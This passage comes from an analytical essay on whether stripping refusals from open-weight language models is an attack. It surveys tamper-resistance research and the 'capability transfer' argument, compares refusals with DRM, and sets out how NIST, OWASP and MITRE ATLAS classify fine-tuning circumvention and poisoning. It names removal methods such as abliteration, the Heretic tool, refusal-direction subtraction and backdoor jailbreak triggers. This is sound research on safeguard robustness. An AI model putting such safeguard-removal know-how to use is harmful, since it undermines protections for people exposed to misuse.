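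Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, did something similar to a research model with 6.9 billion weights. They rescaled pairs of matrices, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged in exact arithmetic. This raised the typical number of steps an attack needed to reach 60% accuracy on its own training questions from 125 to 225, but an attacker could undo the rescaling in one pass, without any training. Rosati and colleagues therefore define a guarantee of resistance over a whole family of attacks, so it must hold against the fastest one. They also require any guarantee about how much computation an attack needs to include such preparation.

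### Objections to the category

Write access is older than language models, as *BadNets*, federated learning and bit-flip attacks show. The definition of model tampering is not limited to language models or refusals, so it would also cover a malicious bit flip in an image classifier. Supporters can answer that those attackers wanted to subvert somebody else's model, while people in the disputed cases want to recover suppressed behaviour. But people who write jailbreak prompts want that too, and they have no write access. Only the access and the purpose together identify the disputed cases. This makes the category less novel than it first appears, although it still fills a gap in the taxonomies of 2006 to 2011.

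The new category also overlaps with the causative category. Che and colleagues count models with fine-tuning APIs among those at risk from tampering, even though the provider's software makes the changes. Some overlap is acceptable in a classification, but the new category is then no reason to stop calling hosted fine-tuning causative.

Another objection is that a category based on access groups together people with different aims. Hossain and colleagues count benign fine-tuning that weakens safeguards as "accidental" tampering. An evaluator may, with permission, make the same changes as an attacker. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reports that a February 2024 search for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, returned 267 results. People can use such models for fiction and role-play as well as for illegal content, and the search found none explicitly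 trained for fraud or other crime.

The usual defence of grouping by access is that developers can't see motives and have to secure the same weak point against everyone. The Berkeley influence axis also excludes motive, and the other axes cover the attacker's goal. This is a good argument for adding write access to the influence axis, but a weaker one for calling everyone who uses that access an attacker.

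The methods in this class also behave differently from one another. Che and colleagues grouped attacks by which models they succeeded on and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on activations. Both deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks. The category describes what an attacker needs, so an evaluator who tests one kind of tampering can't assume the results apply to the others.

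The terms "immunization" and "tamper resistance" may also overstate what defences can do, because they suggest that a remedy exists. Henderson and colleagues themselves warned against over-confidence in self-destructing models. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of defences that slow training, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

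They still see a use for such defences if developers are clear about the setting. In the *safety regime*, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, and slower training may prevent accidental misuse. In the *security regime*, a motivated attacker will look for a way round the safeguard. Their threat model for the security regime excludes anyone with the budget to train a model from scratch or to train a new one to copy the released model's answers.

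## The case that releasing weights hands over a capability and opens no attack surface

An attacker acts against a system that somebody else is trying to protect, and the *capability transfer* view holds that there is no such system when someone downloads published weights. The developer has given the recipients a tool, and anything they later do to their own copies is use of that tool. On this view, removing the model's refusals may be dangerous, but it isn't a problem in adversarial machine learning.

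### The argument in steps

1. An attack needs a system that someone else operates and a rule about that system that the attacker breaks.
2. A person who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own equipment, so they are its operator.
3. When they remove the refusals, they are modifying their own tool.
4. The developer gave away the model's abilities, including the ones that refusals hide, on the day it published the weights. The decision that mattered was therefore the release.

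Older research gives the argument some support. A spammer who retrained a private copy of SpamBayes would not have attacked anybody's mail. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that in traditional adversarial machine learning, even the strongest attackers could read a model's weights but not alter what the model did. Attacking an image classifier would have been trivial if attackers had been allowed to fine-tune it, because they could have trained it to be inaccurate.

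Rando and colleagues draw a different conclusion from this history. They treat building models that resist fine-tuning as a genuine problem in adversarial machine learning, with a strictly more powerful attacker than before and defences that are much harder to test. An evaluator looking for attacks through the weights has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input space. A supporter of capability transfer would say that someone with that much power over a model is its owner rather than an attacker.

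### Who makes the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known general statement of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse with "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks the reader to open a link, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model does not process. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

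Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, where the output is harmful however it is used. They don't discuss whether fine-tuning away refusals is an attack, but their claim that refusals never provided much security supports the capability-transfer argument. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless.

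People who modify models tend to argue from ownership. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* quotes Eric Hartford, who publishes "uncensored" models, as writing "It's my computer, it should do what I want". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program Heretic automates abliteration, told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools", according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

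*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists the controls that stop working once weights are public, including limits on how many requests a user can make, access controls, monitoring, watermarks, and hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. All of them depend on the developer, or someone the developer trusts, running the model. The paper accepts that whoever holds the weights is the operator, but it still calls people who remove safeguards "adversaries", so it treats the holder as a possible attacker too.

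Henderson and Lemley (2025) come closest to making the whole argument, in a legal paper titled *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They ask whether removing safeguards could count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. Some scholars had suggested that it might, because the user gains "unauthorized access" to a part of the model that refusals had closed off. Henderson and Lemley call this "a stretch" for open weights, since the provider "has already given the user access to the entirety of the model". They rely on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision under which people with lawful access to a system don't violate the Act merely by using it in a forbidden way. Despite doubting that removing safeguards is hacking, Henderson has also worked on making it harder, as lead author of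 *Self-Destructing Models*.

### For release and for restriction

People who accept the argument can still disagree about whether developers should release weights. Weidmann wants everyone to have access to unrestricted models because he fears that the powerful will otherwise keep them and stay in power permanently. He is working to keep Heretic available even if hosting sites take down abliterated models. Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious. They argue that open and closed releases may differ little in safety if the important defences are outside the model. But they say this has to be checked for each kind of misuse by estimating the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible by other means.

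The same premises can support restriction. If the developer can't control a model after release, the only dependable control comes before it. Henderson and Lemley quote policy options from a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. One is mandatory staged release, in which the developer gives access to progressively more people while studying the effects. Another is for a government agency to review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. Neither option depends on refusals surviving in a downloaded copy.

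According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers lose the ability to observe or trace how people use a model once its weights are out. This is another reason for caution before release, because a company that publishes the weights may never see abuse and can't take the copies back. If it hosts the model instead, it can start with loose rules and tighten them when it sees abuse.

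"It isn't an attack" can therefore mean that there is little to worry about, or that the time to worry was before the release. Choosing between these readings requires further claims about how much harm a release adds and who should have powerful tools. Henderson and Lemley prefer laws that restrict only bad uses of AI, which would not restrict releasing or editing weights.

### The comparison with digital rights management

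Publishers of films and games have spent decades trying to control what people do on their own machines, using methods known as digital rights management (DRM). In a typical scheme, the publisher encrypts a film, and an approved player holds the key and decrypts the film only under certain conditions, for example if the disc is genuine. This scheme is weak because the player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the owner's machine contains both the encrypted film and the means to decrypt it.

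Publishers can hide the key in confusing code, put it in a chip that is hard to probe, or make the player check with a server. These measures delay copying and make it harder. In 1999, about three years after the first DVD players came out, programmers published DeCSS, a small program that undid DVD encryption. Delay can still be worth paying for, since a new game may earn much of its money soon after it comes out. But only one skilled person has to break the protection, because everyone else can use that person's program or unprotected copy.

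Refusal training resembles DRM because the developer ships the knowledge along with a control meant to limit access to it. It is weaker than DRM in most respects, because the weights aren't encrypted and refusals are easy to remove. Michigan Public reports that removing them with Heretic takes two lines of instructions and as little as a few minutes. Many people don't have to run Heretic, because they can download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024.

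DRM also has legal support that refusals seem to lack. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) explains that Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it unlawful to get round measures that prevent unauthorised access to copyrighted works, including films, games and software. A developer might argue that refusals are such a measure because they stop a model from reciting memorised copyrighted text. Henderson and Lemley think this claim would probably fail. Users get round refusals by accident, for instance by putting a request in the past tense or by customising a model with the developer's own tools. The Copyright Office also took the position that bypassing guardrails, or fine-tuning in ways that avoid them, is not circumvention under Section 1201.

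The comparison fails because a film company has to put the film it wants to protect on the disc, while a language model can be useful for programming or translation without knowing how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the developer removes documents on that subject before pre-training, and the model doesn't pick up the knowledge elsewhere, an attacker has nothing to unlock. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that such filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than safeguards that fine-tuning can reverse. An attacker can still try to teach the model what it lacks, but they first have to find the material, and a tool for removing safeguards, such as Heretic, won't help.

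Unlearning is meant to offer the same benefit without changing the pre-training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls it an important frontier for open-weight models. But the models that Che and colleagues tested often recovered their "unlearned" biology knowledge after a few steps of fine-tuning, so much of it was still in the weights. Filtering is also limited, because it suits specialised knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Nobody can filter out phishing while keeping the ability to write a persuasive email.

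Filtering is consistent with the view that releasing weights transfers a capability, and it makes that view more precise. The release still determines what the recipient gets, but the developer can choose to hand over less. A developer who accepts this view has more reason to examine what the weights contain and less reason to rely on how the model answers.

### Licences and training as rules

Developers attach conditions to the models they release, and the argument has to account for them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to enable functions that Meta disabled. An attack requires a broken rule, and a user who does either of these things seems to break one. Developers express much the same wish in the model itself, through safety training.

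NVIDIA went further in the October 2025 version of its Open Model License. A single clause covers safety guardrails, encryption and digital rights management, and users who disable any of them automatically lose their rights under the licence unless they replace it with a substantially similar guardrail. An earlier version had no such exception and also applied to anyone who reduced "the efficacy of" a guardrail, which fine-tuning on harmless data can do by accident. Read literally, the clause could have ended the licence of a developer who only wanted a better chatbot. Meta's Llama 4 policy avoids this with the word "intentionally", which is missing from the otherwise similar rule for its Chameleon model.

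The usual reply is that breaking a licence is a broken promise and not an attack. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the promise is enforceable. An open-source licence normally works by threatening to withdraw permission to copy a copyrighted work. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, which they think likely, the developer has no such permission to withdraw. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences. By 2025, model developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. Courts may be more willing to uphold a ban on harmful uses than a ban on competing with the developer, though Henderson and Lemley expect legal challenges to both.

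A rule can exist without a court to back it, so weak enforcement doesn't settle the question. A better reply is that licences are a poor basis for deciding what counts as an attack. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) contains no guardrail clause, and its grant of rights is irrevocable unless the user starts certain lawsuits. If the licence decided the matter, the same edit to the same kind of weights would be an attack under NVIDIA's 2025 terms and ordinary use under its 2026 terms. A licence can show that the developer objected, but it doesn't put the developer in charge of a system that the user now runs.

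Some people think a developer's responsibility continues after release. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers who publish weights must build safeguards into them and accept this work "as part of the openness itself". Those who see release as handing over a capability can accept that duty and still hold that removing the safeguards isn't an attack on the developer. Similarly, a car maker may have a duty to fit a speed limiter, and an owner who removes it may break the law, but the owner hasn't attacked the car maker.

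### Harm to other people, and to other models

Edited models can hurt people who never agreed to their use. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for destroying a building. Someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and nobody can count such cases, because the models run on users' own computers.

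On the capability-transfer view, releasing weights can still contribute to harm, but the attack is on someone other than the model. In a phishing campaign, the target is the person who receives the email, and the modified model is part of the attacker's equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to defend the places where attackers use a model's output follows from this view. The argument works less well for someone who publishes an unlocked model, since they may supply many attackers without attacking anyone themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a single modification can put a compromised model in the hands of many users.

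Released weights can also help someone attack a system that another company runs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors may be able to use an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to study from outside. This is an attack surface in the ordinary sense, and it resembles the case in the 2006 paper where an adversary practises on a public copy of an intrusion detector. The claim that release opens no attack surface can therefore be true of the holder's own copy, but not of every system that the copy helps the holder understand.

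### Raising the attacker's cost

Much of security consists of making attacks require more resources, and researchers who try to protect released weights describe their work in those terms. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the defender publishes a model, and the attacker can change the weights freely but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. Like the work on immunization, the paper leaves out attackers with the resources to train their own model. Whether or not such defences work, their goal is an ordinary one for security, and it still makes sense when the attacker owns the machine.

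DRM is a problem for the capability-transfer argument. People who work on software protection routinely speak of attacks on their schemes, even though the attacker, whom they call the "man at the end", is often the customer who bought the program. If that usage is legitimate, an attack doesn't need a system that someone else operates, and the argument's opening premise is false as a general statement about security. The premise fits the Berkeley papers much better, because in their games the defender still holds the learned function when the attacker acts.

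Supporters can still question how much protection comes from the extra effort needed to remove safeguards. Once one person removes them from published weights, others can use copies of the unlocked model without repeating the work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so refusals may at least stop casual misuse. Ready-made copies and tools like Heretic reduce the skill users need, though they still need some incentive.

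### Where the provider stays in charge

This argument does not carry over easily to a fine-tuning API, because the provider still operates the system. A customer who gets harmful data past the provider's checks is breaking the provider's rules, so doing this counts as an attack by the argument's own test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models. A provider can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals more about the user's purpose than any single request, and can suspend the account. They add that in 2024 there was little reliable evidence of how well this worked, because developers disclosed little.

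A dispute over copyright rules shows how much control a host has over access. In 2024, researchers who wanted to test AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs asked for an exemption from Section 1201, the anti-circumvention law. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Copyright Office recommended against it, saying that the obstacles they described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. A provider can shut out a researcher or an attacker by closing an account, but it can't do this to someone who has already downloaded the weights.

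## How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS classify fine-tuning and model tampering

Companies can check an AI product against public catalogues of known threats. Three of these are a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency; a ranked list of risks from OWASP, a software security project; and ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. They differ on how to classify fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals, in ways that roughly match the three views. NIST has created a new category for it, MITRE's definition of model poisoning is broad enough to include it, and OWASP's list has no obvious place for it.

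### NIST's edition of January 2024

In the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (which has the same title as the 2011 Berkeley paper), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as spam filters, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They classify attacks partly by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control.

NIST's taxonomy lists *model control* as one of six capabilities that attackers on predictive AI may have. An attacker with this capability takes over the model's parameters by inserting a hidden trigger or by sending malicious updates in federated learning. In both examples, other people rely on the altered model.

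The list for generative AI has four capabilities: control of training data, control of source code, control of resources such as web pages that the model reads while running, and the ability to send queries. It omits model control, so it has no entry for somebody who rewrites a language model's weights, even though the same edition mentions model poisoning as a risk to generative AI. The omission may mean little, because Vassilev and colleagues introduce these four as "novel" capabilities and model control wasn't new.

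They did know that safeguards could fail after release. In their closing discussion, they warn that fine-tuning a chatbot for a new use may "degrade the safety alignment", but they treat this as a side effect of customisation. They also note how easily researchers had subverted open models, but treat that as a policy question about whether open models should be allowed. They point out that society accepts public access to strong cryptography but not to uncontrolled genetic engineering, and leave the question open. Their position is close to the capability-transfer view.

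The 2024 edition also has an attacker goal specific to generative AI called *abuse*, which means repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives, for example to promote hate speech or produce malicious code. The definition doesn't mention safeguards, so someone who got a fully compliant model to write malware would commit an abuse violation even though they bypassed no safeguards. Removing a model's refusals out of curiosity would not be an abuse violation.

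### What changed in March 2025

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) revised the NIST taxonomy with two new co-authors, one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK AI Security Institute. They added model control to the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI, describing it as the ability to modify parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". Attackers use this capability for model poisoning and for *fine-tuning circumvention*, which removes refusals or other safeguards built into the model.

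| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model control over predictive AI | Hidden triggers and malicious federated updates | Unchanged |
| Model control over generative AI | Not listed | Fine-tuning APIs and open weights |
| Goal that covers harmful use | Abuse: repurposing the system | Misuse enablement: circumventing restrictions |
| Loss of refusals through fine-tuning | A risk of customisation | An attack, if deliberate |
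| Open weights | A policy dilemma | A source of attacker capability |

In *misuse enablement*, the attacker deliberately circumvents "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use", such as safety training and system prompts. The attack is complete once the restriction is gone, whatever the person does next. The curious person who removes refusals may now count as an attacker, while the person who gets malware from a fully compliant model no longer does, because they circumvented no restriction.

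This change lets Vassilev and colleagues classify techniques for getting round restrictions without deciding which uses are harmful. They point out that these techniques are often the same for different models and different kinds of misuse, even though developers disagree about which uses to forbid.

The word "deliberately" also means that a developer who fine-tunes on harmless data and accidentally removes the safeguards has not carried out an attack. The glossary omits the word and refers only to "a circumvention", but the taxonomy excludes flaws that arise outside adversarial use, so the accidental case is probably out of scope either way.

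### Where circumvention meets poisoning

NIST's new category doesn't fully separate hosted fine-tuning from data poisoning. The 2025 edition counts fine-tuning through an API as model control, even though the provider's software changes the weights. But the customer also seems to have *training data control*, which the main text defines as control of a subset of the training data and the glossary defines as control of "some or all" of it.

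The glossary also defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage, which for generative AI often includes fine-tuning. Read literally, this definition means that a customer who uploads ten harmful examples commits poisoning as well as fine-tuning circumvention. The definition is therefore compatible with the view that harmful fine-tuning is a causative attack.

The examples suggest a narrower idea of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues class it as data poisoning when an attacker uses poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in a language model, so that a particular word or phrase works as a universal jailbreak. This attack weakens refusals, as fine-tuning circumvention does, but the attacker secretly adds data to someone else's training run, whereas the customer of a fine-tuning API orders the run.

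That difference affects how hard the attack is. In the part on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require adversarial control over the training process. Their examples of real attacks all exploited systems that kept learning after release:

- Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of interaction with Twitter users had poisoned it.
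- Attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

A fine-tuning API removes this difficulty, since the provider sells some control over training to anyone with an account. The remark about difficulty wasn't about such services, and elsewhere the same edition calls poisoning of generative models potentially practical, because a small share of the data may be enough. Still, NIST has good reason to keep hosted fine-tuning and poisoning apart, since a reader who treated hosted fine-tuning as poisoning and then looked up how likely poisoning was could be badly misled.

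### Who owns a downloaded model

Whether an act fits the definition of misuse enablement depends on who counts as the system's "owner". When a company hosts a model, the company is presumably the owner, so a customer who gets around its safeguards fits the definition. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, "owner" could mean the developer or the person running the copy.

Vassilev and colleagues probably regard the developer as the model's owner. They explain the definition by referring to misuse that "model developers seek to prevent", and they list open weights as one way an attacker gets model control. If downloading a model made someone its owner in this sense, few people could commit fine-tuning circumvention with open weights, because they would have to tamper with someone else's copy.

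The wording also supports the other reading. The definition refers to the owner of the *system*, and a person who runs a model on their own computer owns that system in the ordinary sense. They can't really circumvent a restriction that they are free to lift. The 2025 edition also describes open release as making weights available "for re-use and modification", which would be an odd description if modifying them counted as an attack.

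The matter is more complicated when a company deploys someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, adds a system prompt that limits it to questions about banking, and offers it to customers. A customer who gets round the prompt circumvents the company's restriction. If the company removes the developer's safety training before launch, it defies the developer but not the owner of the banking system, because the company is the owner.

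NIST's general guidance on terms doesn't resolve this, because it uses "AI system", "AI technology" and "AI applications" interchangeably and allows "system" to mean the organisation around the technology. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, so its wording has no legal force. Replacing "owner" with "developer or operator" would bring open weights clearly within the definition. It would also make explicit the disputed assumption that a developer's restrictions still count after it has given the model away.

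### A category without an identifier

NIST's index numbers attack types, but fine-tuning circumvention has no number. Under misuse enablement (NISTAML.04), the index lists only prompt injection (NISTAML.018). In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues place fine-tuning circumvention under misuse in their diagram of attacks on generative AI, mention it once in the list of capabilities and define it in the glossary, but they give it no section or mitigations of its own.

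The numbers that sound relevant don't fit well:

- NISTAML.037 appears in the text beside training-time attacks in general, but the index files it under privacy.
- NISTAML.027, "misaligned outputs", belongs to attacks in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads.
- NISTAML.051, model poisoning, covers suppliers who offer maliciously designed models to other people.

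A company that records threats by number could use only the general identifier, NISTAML.04. The lack of a more specific one may be an oversight, since the index's misuse entry also omits the poisoned data that creates a universal jailbreak.

The glossary also defines fine-tuning circumvention narrowly, as "fine-tuning to remove model refusal behaviour" or other safeguards, so abliteration would not count, although it can have the same result. The list of capabilities is broader because it starts from an attacker who can modify parameters. That description covers weight orthogonalization but not activation ablation, which leaves the parameters unchanged, even though the two edits are equivalent.

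The absence of mitigations matters more. The closest list of mitigations covers prompt-based attacks and follows a life-cycle map for models that a provider offers for "broad-scale query access". Several of its measures, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, could be adapted to hosted fine-tuning but not to downloaded weights.

Other measures on the list might still help after release. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make a model worse at generalising and at detecting harmful content. They also mention unlearning, but Che and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning could often reverse it. Finally, they suggest making society more resilient, for example by having defenders use AI to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. This approach doesn't depend on a model's refusals surviving,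 and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of it.

### OWASP's list and the company that receives a bad model

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, maintains a list of the ten most critical security risks in applications built on large language models. This focus on applications limits who can appear as a victim. The list is mainly for people who build or run them.

OWASP's 2023 list covered the poisoning of training data. The 2025 entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, added the model to the title. According to Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, the 2025 entry extends to pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources. It also covers models from shared repositories that may contain backdoors or malware.

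*LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, in its Japanese translation, describes data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. The possible results include harmful output and damage to a model's "ethical behaviour". A provider could reasonably apply this description to a hostile customer who uploads harmful examples for fine-tuning.

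The entry's reasoning applies less well to that customer. It classifies data poisoning as an integrity attack because tampering with training data affects a model's ability to make accurate predictions, which is much like the Berkeley group's idea of a misled classifier. But a model that has lost its refusals may answer ordinary questions as accurately as before, and the customer who wrote the dataset has not tampered with anyone else's data.

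OWASP's 2025 list puts adapters under a separate entry, supply chain, which ranks third. *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, by chipkkang9, summarises this entry as the question of whether external models, datasets, adapters, packages or vendors can compromise an application. Timeplus' slides on the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, give the example of fine-tuned copies of open-weight models that people upload again. These copies can hide backdoors, and nobody can trace where they came from.

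Whether this entry applies to the adapters that strip safeguards from Llama 3 depends on the recipient. A company that installs one believing that it improves customer service has a supply-chain problem, whereas a person who installs it to get a model that never refuses gets what they wanted.

The 2026 revision keeps both headings but ranks each one place lower. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists supply chain fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. None of the ten headings mentions a user who strips the safeguards from a private copy. This supports the capability-transfer view only weakly, because OWASP hasn't argued that such a person is harmless or isn't an attacker. Its list covers risks to applications, so it has little reason to include someone who threatens no particular application.

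### What MITRE counts as poisoning

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020) catalogues tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Its data had reached version 2026.07 by the middle of 2026. D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the definitions of ATLAS techniques.

The main ATLAS technique for tampering is AML.T0018. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* defines it as covering adversaries who directly manipulate a model "to change its behavior or introduce malicious code", by changing its weights, altering its architecture or embedding malware. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* refers to an ATLAS technique called "Backdoor ML Model", which seems to be an earlier name for the same technique. The earlier name seems narrower because a backdoor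 normally has to be hidden from somebody, while an adversary can manipulate a model openly.

Under that technique is AML.T0018.000, *Poison AI Model*. It is the broadest definition of poisoning in the three catalogues. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, adversaries may poison a model in any of these ways:

- by directly manipulating its weights
- by training it on poisoned data
- by fine-tuning it further
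- by otherwise interfering with its training process

This puts fine-tuning and weight orthogonalization under one heading, which neither the Berkeley taxonomy nor NIST's glossary does. It also leaves out the question of what share of the data the attacker controls. Supporters of the causative label can cite it as evidence that security specialists already use "poisoning" for more than contaminated data. However, a definition that includes direct edits to the weights is no longer tied to training data, which was central to the Berkeley definitions.

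Weight orthogonalization may fall under AML.T0018.000 and activation ablation under AML.T0018.001, which covers changes to a model's architecture. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, these changes include adding "pre or post-processing operations". Code that subtracts the refusal direction between layers is at least similar to this.

The definitions also leave some doubt about whether tampering with a private copy counts. Manipulating a model is supposed to give the adversary "a persistent change in the system", which most naturally means somebody else's system. MITRE lists the effects of poisoning as a general loss of performance and changes limited to particular categories, topics, concepts or facts, but doesn't mention the removal of refusals. A person who fine-tunes their own download performs one of the listed acts, but there is no victim's system in which the change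 could persist.

MITRE treats model access mostly as a way to prepare an attack elsewhere. Its technique *Full AI Model Access* (AML.T0044) describes an adversary who fully knows a model's architecture and parameters and may take a copy away to design and test attacks offline. This technique concerns reading the weights, whereas NIST's model control concerns changing them.

MITRE also doesn't include downloading a published model among the routes it lists under the general tactic. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Access* mentions three routes, all for a model that somebody else is running: access to the machine that houses it, a public API, and a product or service that uses it.

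Another technique, AML.T0112.001, covers downloaded files, but the downloader is the victim. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts* explains that adversaries can hide malware in a model or dataset and compromise any system that loads it. This is possible because opening a file in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code inside it.

The VirusTotal incident that Vassilev and colleagues describe comes from MITRE's catalogue too. It is a causative attack of the old kind.

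MITRE has done less to connect these techniques to defences. D3FEND relates attacks to countermeasures through artifacts, which are the files, processes and other digital objects that an attack affects. It lists no artifacts for AML.T0018, AML.T0018.000 or AML.T0044, so a defender who looks up model poisoning there finds a definition but no suggested defence.

### One fine-tuned model under the three schemes

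Suppose a person downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing, and keeps the result for their own use. The table gives the entry in each scheme closest to this case.

| Scheme | Nearest entry | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Fine-tuning circumvention, under misuse enablement (NISTAML.04) | The use of open weights to remove refusals | The person may be the system's "owner" |
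| OWASP, 2026 | Data and model poisoning (fifth), but only loosely | Harmful fine-tuning data | No application or deceived company is at risk |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Further fine-tuning that changes the weights | Nobody else's system has changed |

NIST's entry matches the example best because it covers both the access and the purpose. ATLAS describes the act well but covers little of the purpose. Each scheme is hard to apply to the example, though, because the person who alters the model is the only one who relies on it.

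The same weights are much easier to classify if the person uploads the model under an innocent description and a company builds a product on it. NIST's supply-chain entry for model poisoning, NISTAML.051, is then a plausible match, though its examples concern models with backdoors or targeted faults. OWASP's supply-chain entry clearly applies, and so does MITRE's Poison AI Model, because the change now persists in the company's system.

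Hosted fine-tuning is also easier to classify. If the customer sends the same dataset to a provider's API, the provider owns the system and sets the restrictions, so NIST's definition clearly applies. MITRE's definition also fits better, since the altered model is on the provider's servers. A provider could even use OWASP's poisoning entry, although it was written for a different kind of victim.

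## Whether limits on contaminated data apply when the attacker supplies all of it

Calling hosted fine-tuning a causative attack would be more useful if the mathematical results on causative attacks also applied to it. Theorists had worked out how much bad data a learner can withstand, and their answers usually depended on the contamination fraction, which is the attacker's share of the training set. Huang and colleagues, for example, plotted the damage to SpamBayes for shares up to 10%, but a customer who writes a whole fine-tuning set has a share of 100%.

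### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

The earliest theory of learning against an adversary that Barreno and colleagues knew of dates from 1993. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that has to discover a hidden rule for sorting events into two classes, such as intrusions and normal traffic. The learner asks for examples of each class, and each time there is a probability β that an adversary supplies the example instead. The adversary knows the rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. With high probability, the learner must settle on a fixed rule that misclassifies less than a share ε of each class. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can do this unless

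β < ε/(1 + ε)

To keep errors below 10%, the attacker's share therefore has to be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

Their proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose there are four kinds of network event. A is known to be an intrusion and B is known to be normal. One of C and D is an intrusion and the other is normal, and the learner has to find out which. Honest examples of intrusions are 90% A and 10% whichever of C and D really is an intrusion. The adversary's examples of "intrusions" are always the other one. If the adversary supplies 9.1% of the examples labelled as intrusions, the full set is 81.8% A, 9.1% C and 9.1% D in both situations. The adversary can do the same with normal events, so the learner can't work out which of C and D is the intrusion however many examples it collects. A wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class. An adversary with a larger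 share can produce the same mixture by sending honest examples part of the time.

Solving the inequality for ε gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when the attacker has a given share.

| Attacker's share β | Limit on guaranteed error, β/(1 − β) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 9.1% | 10% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

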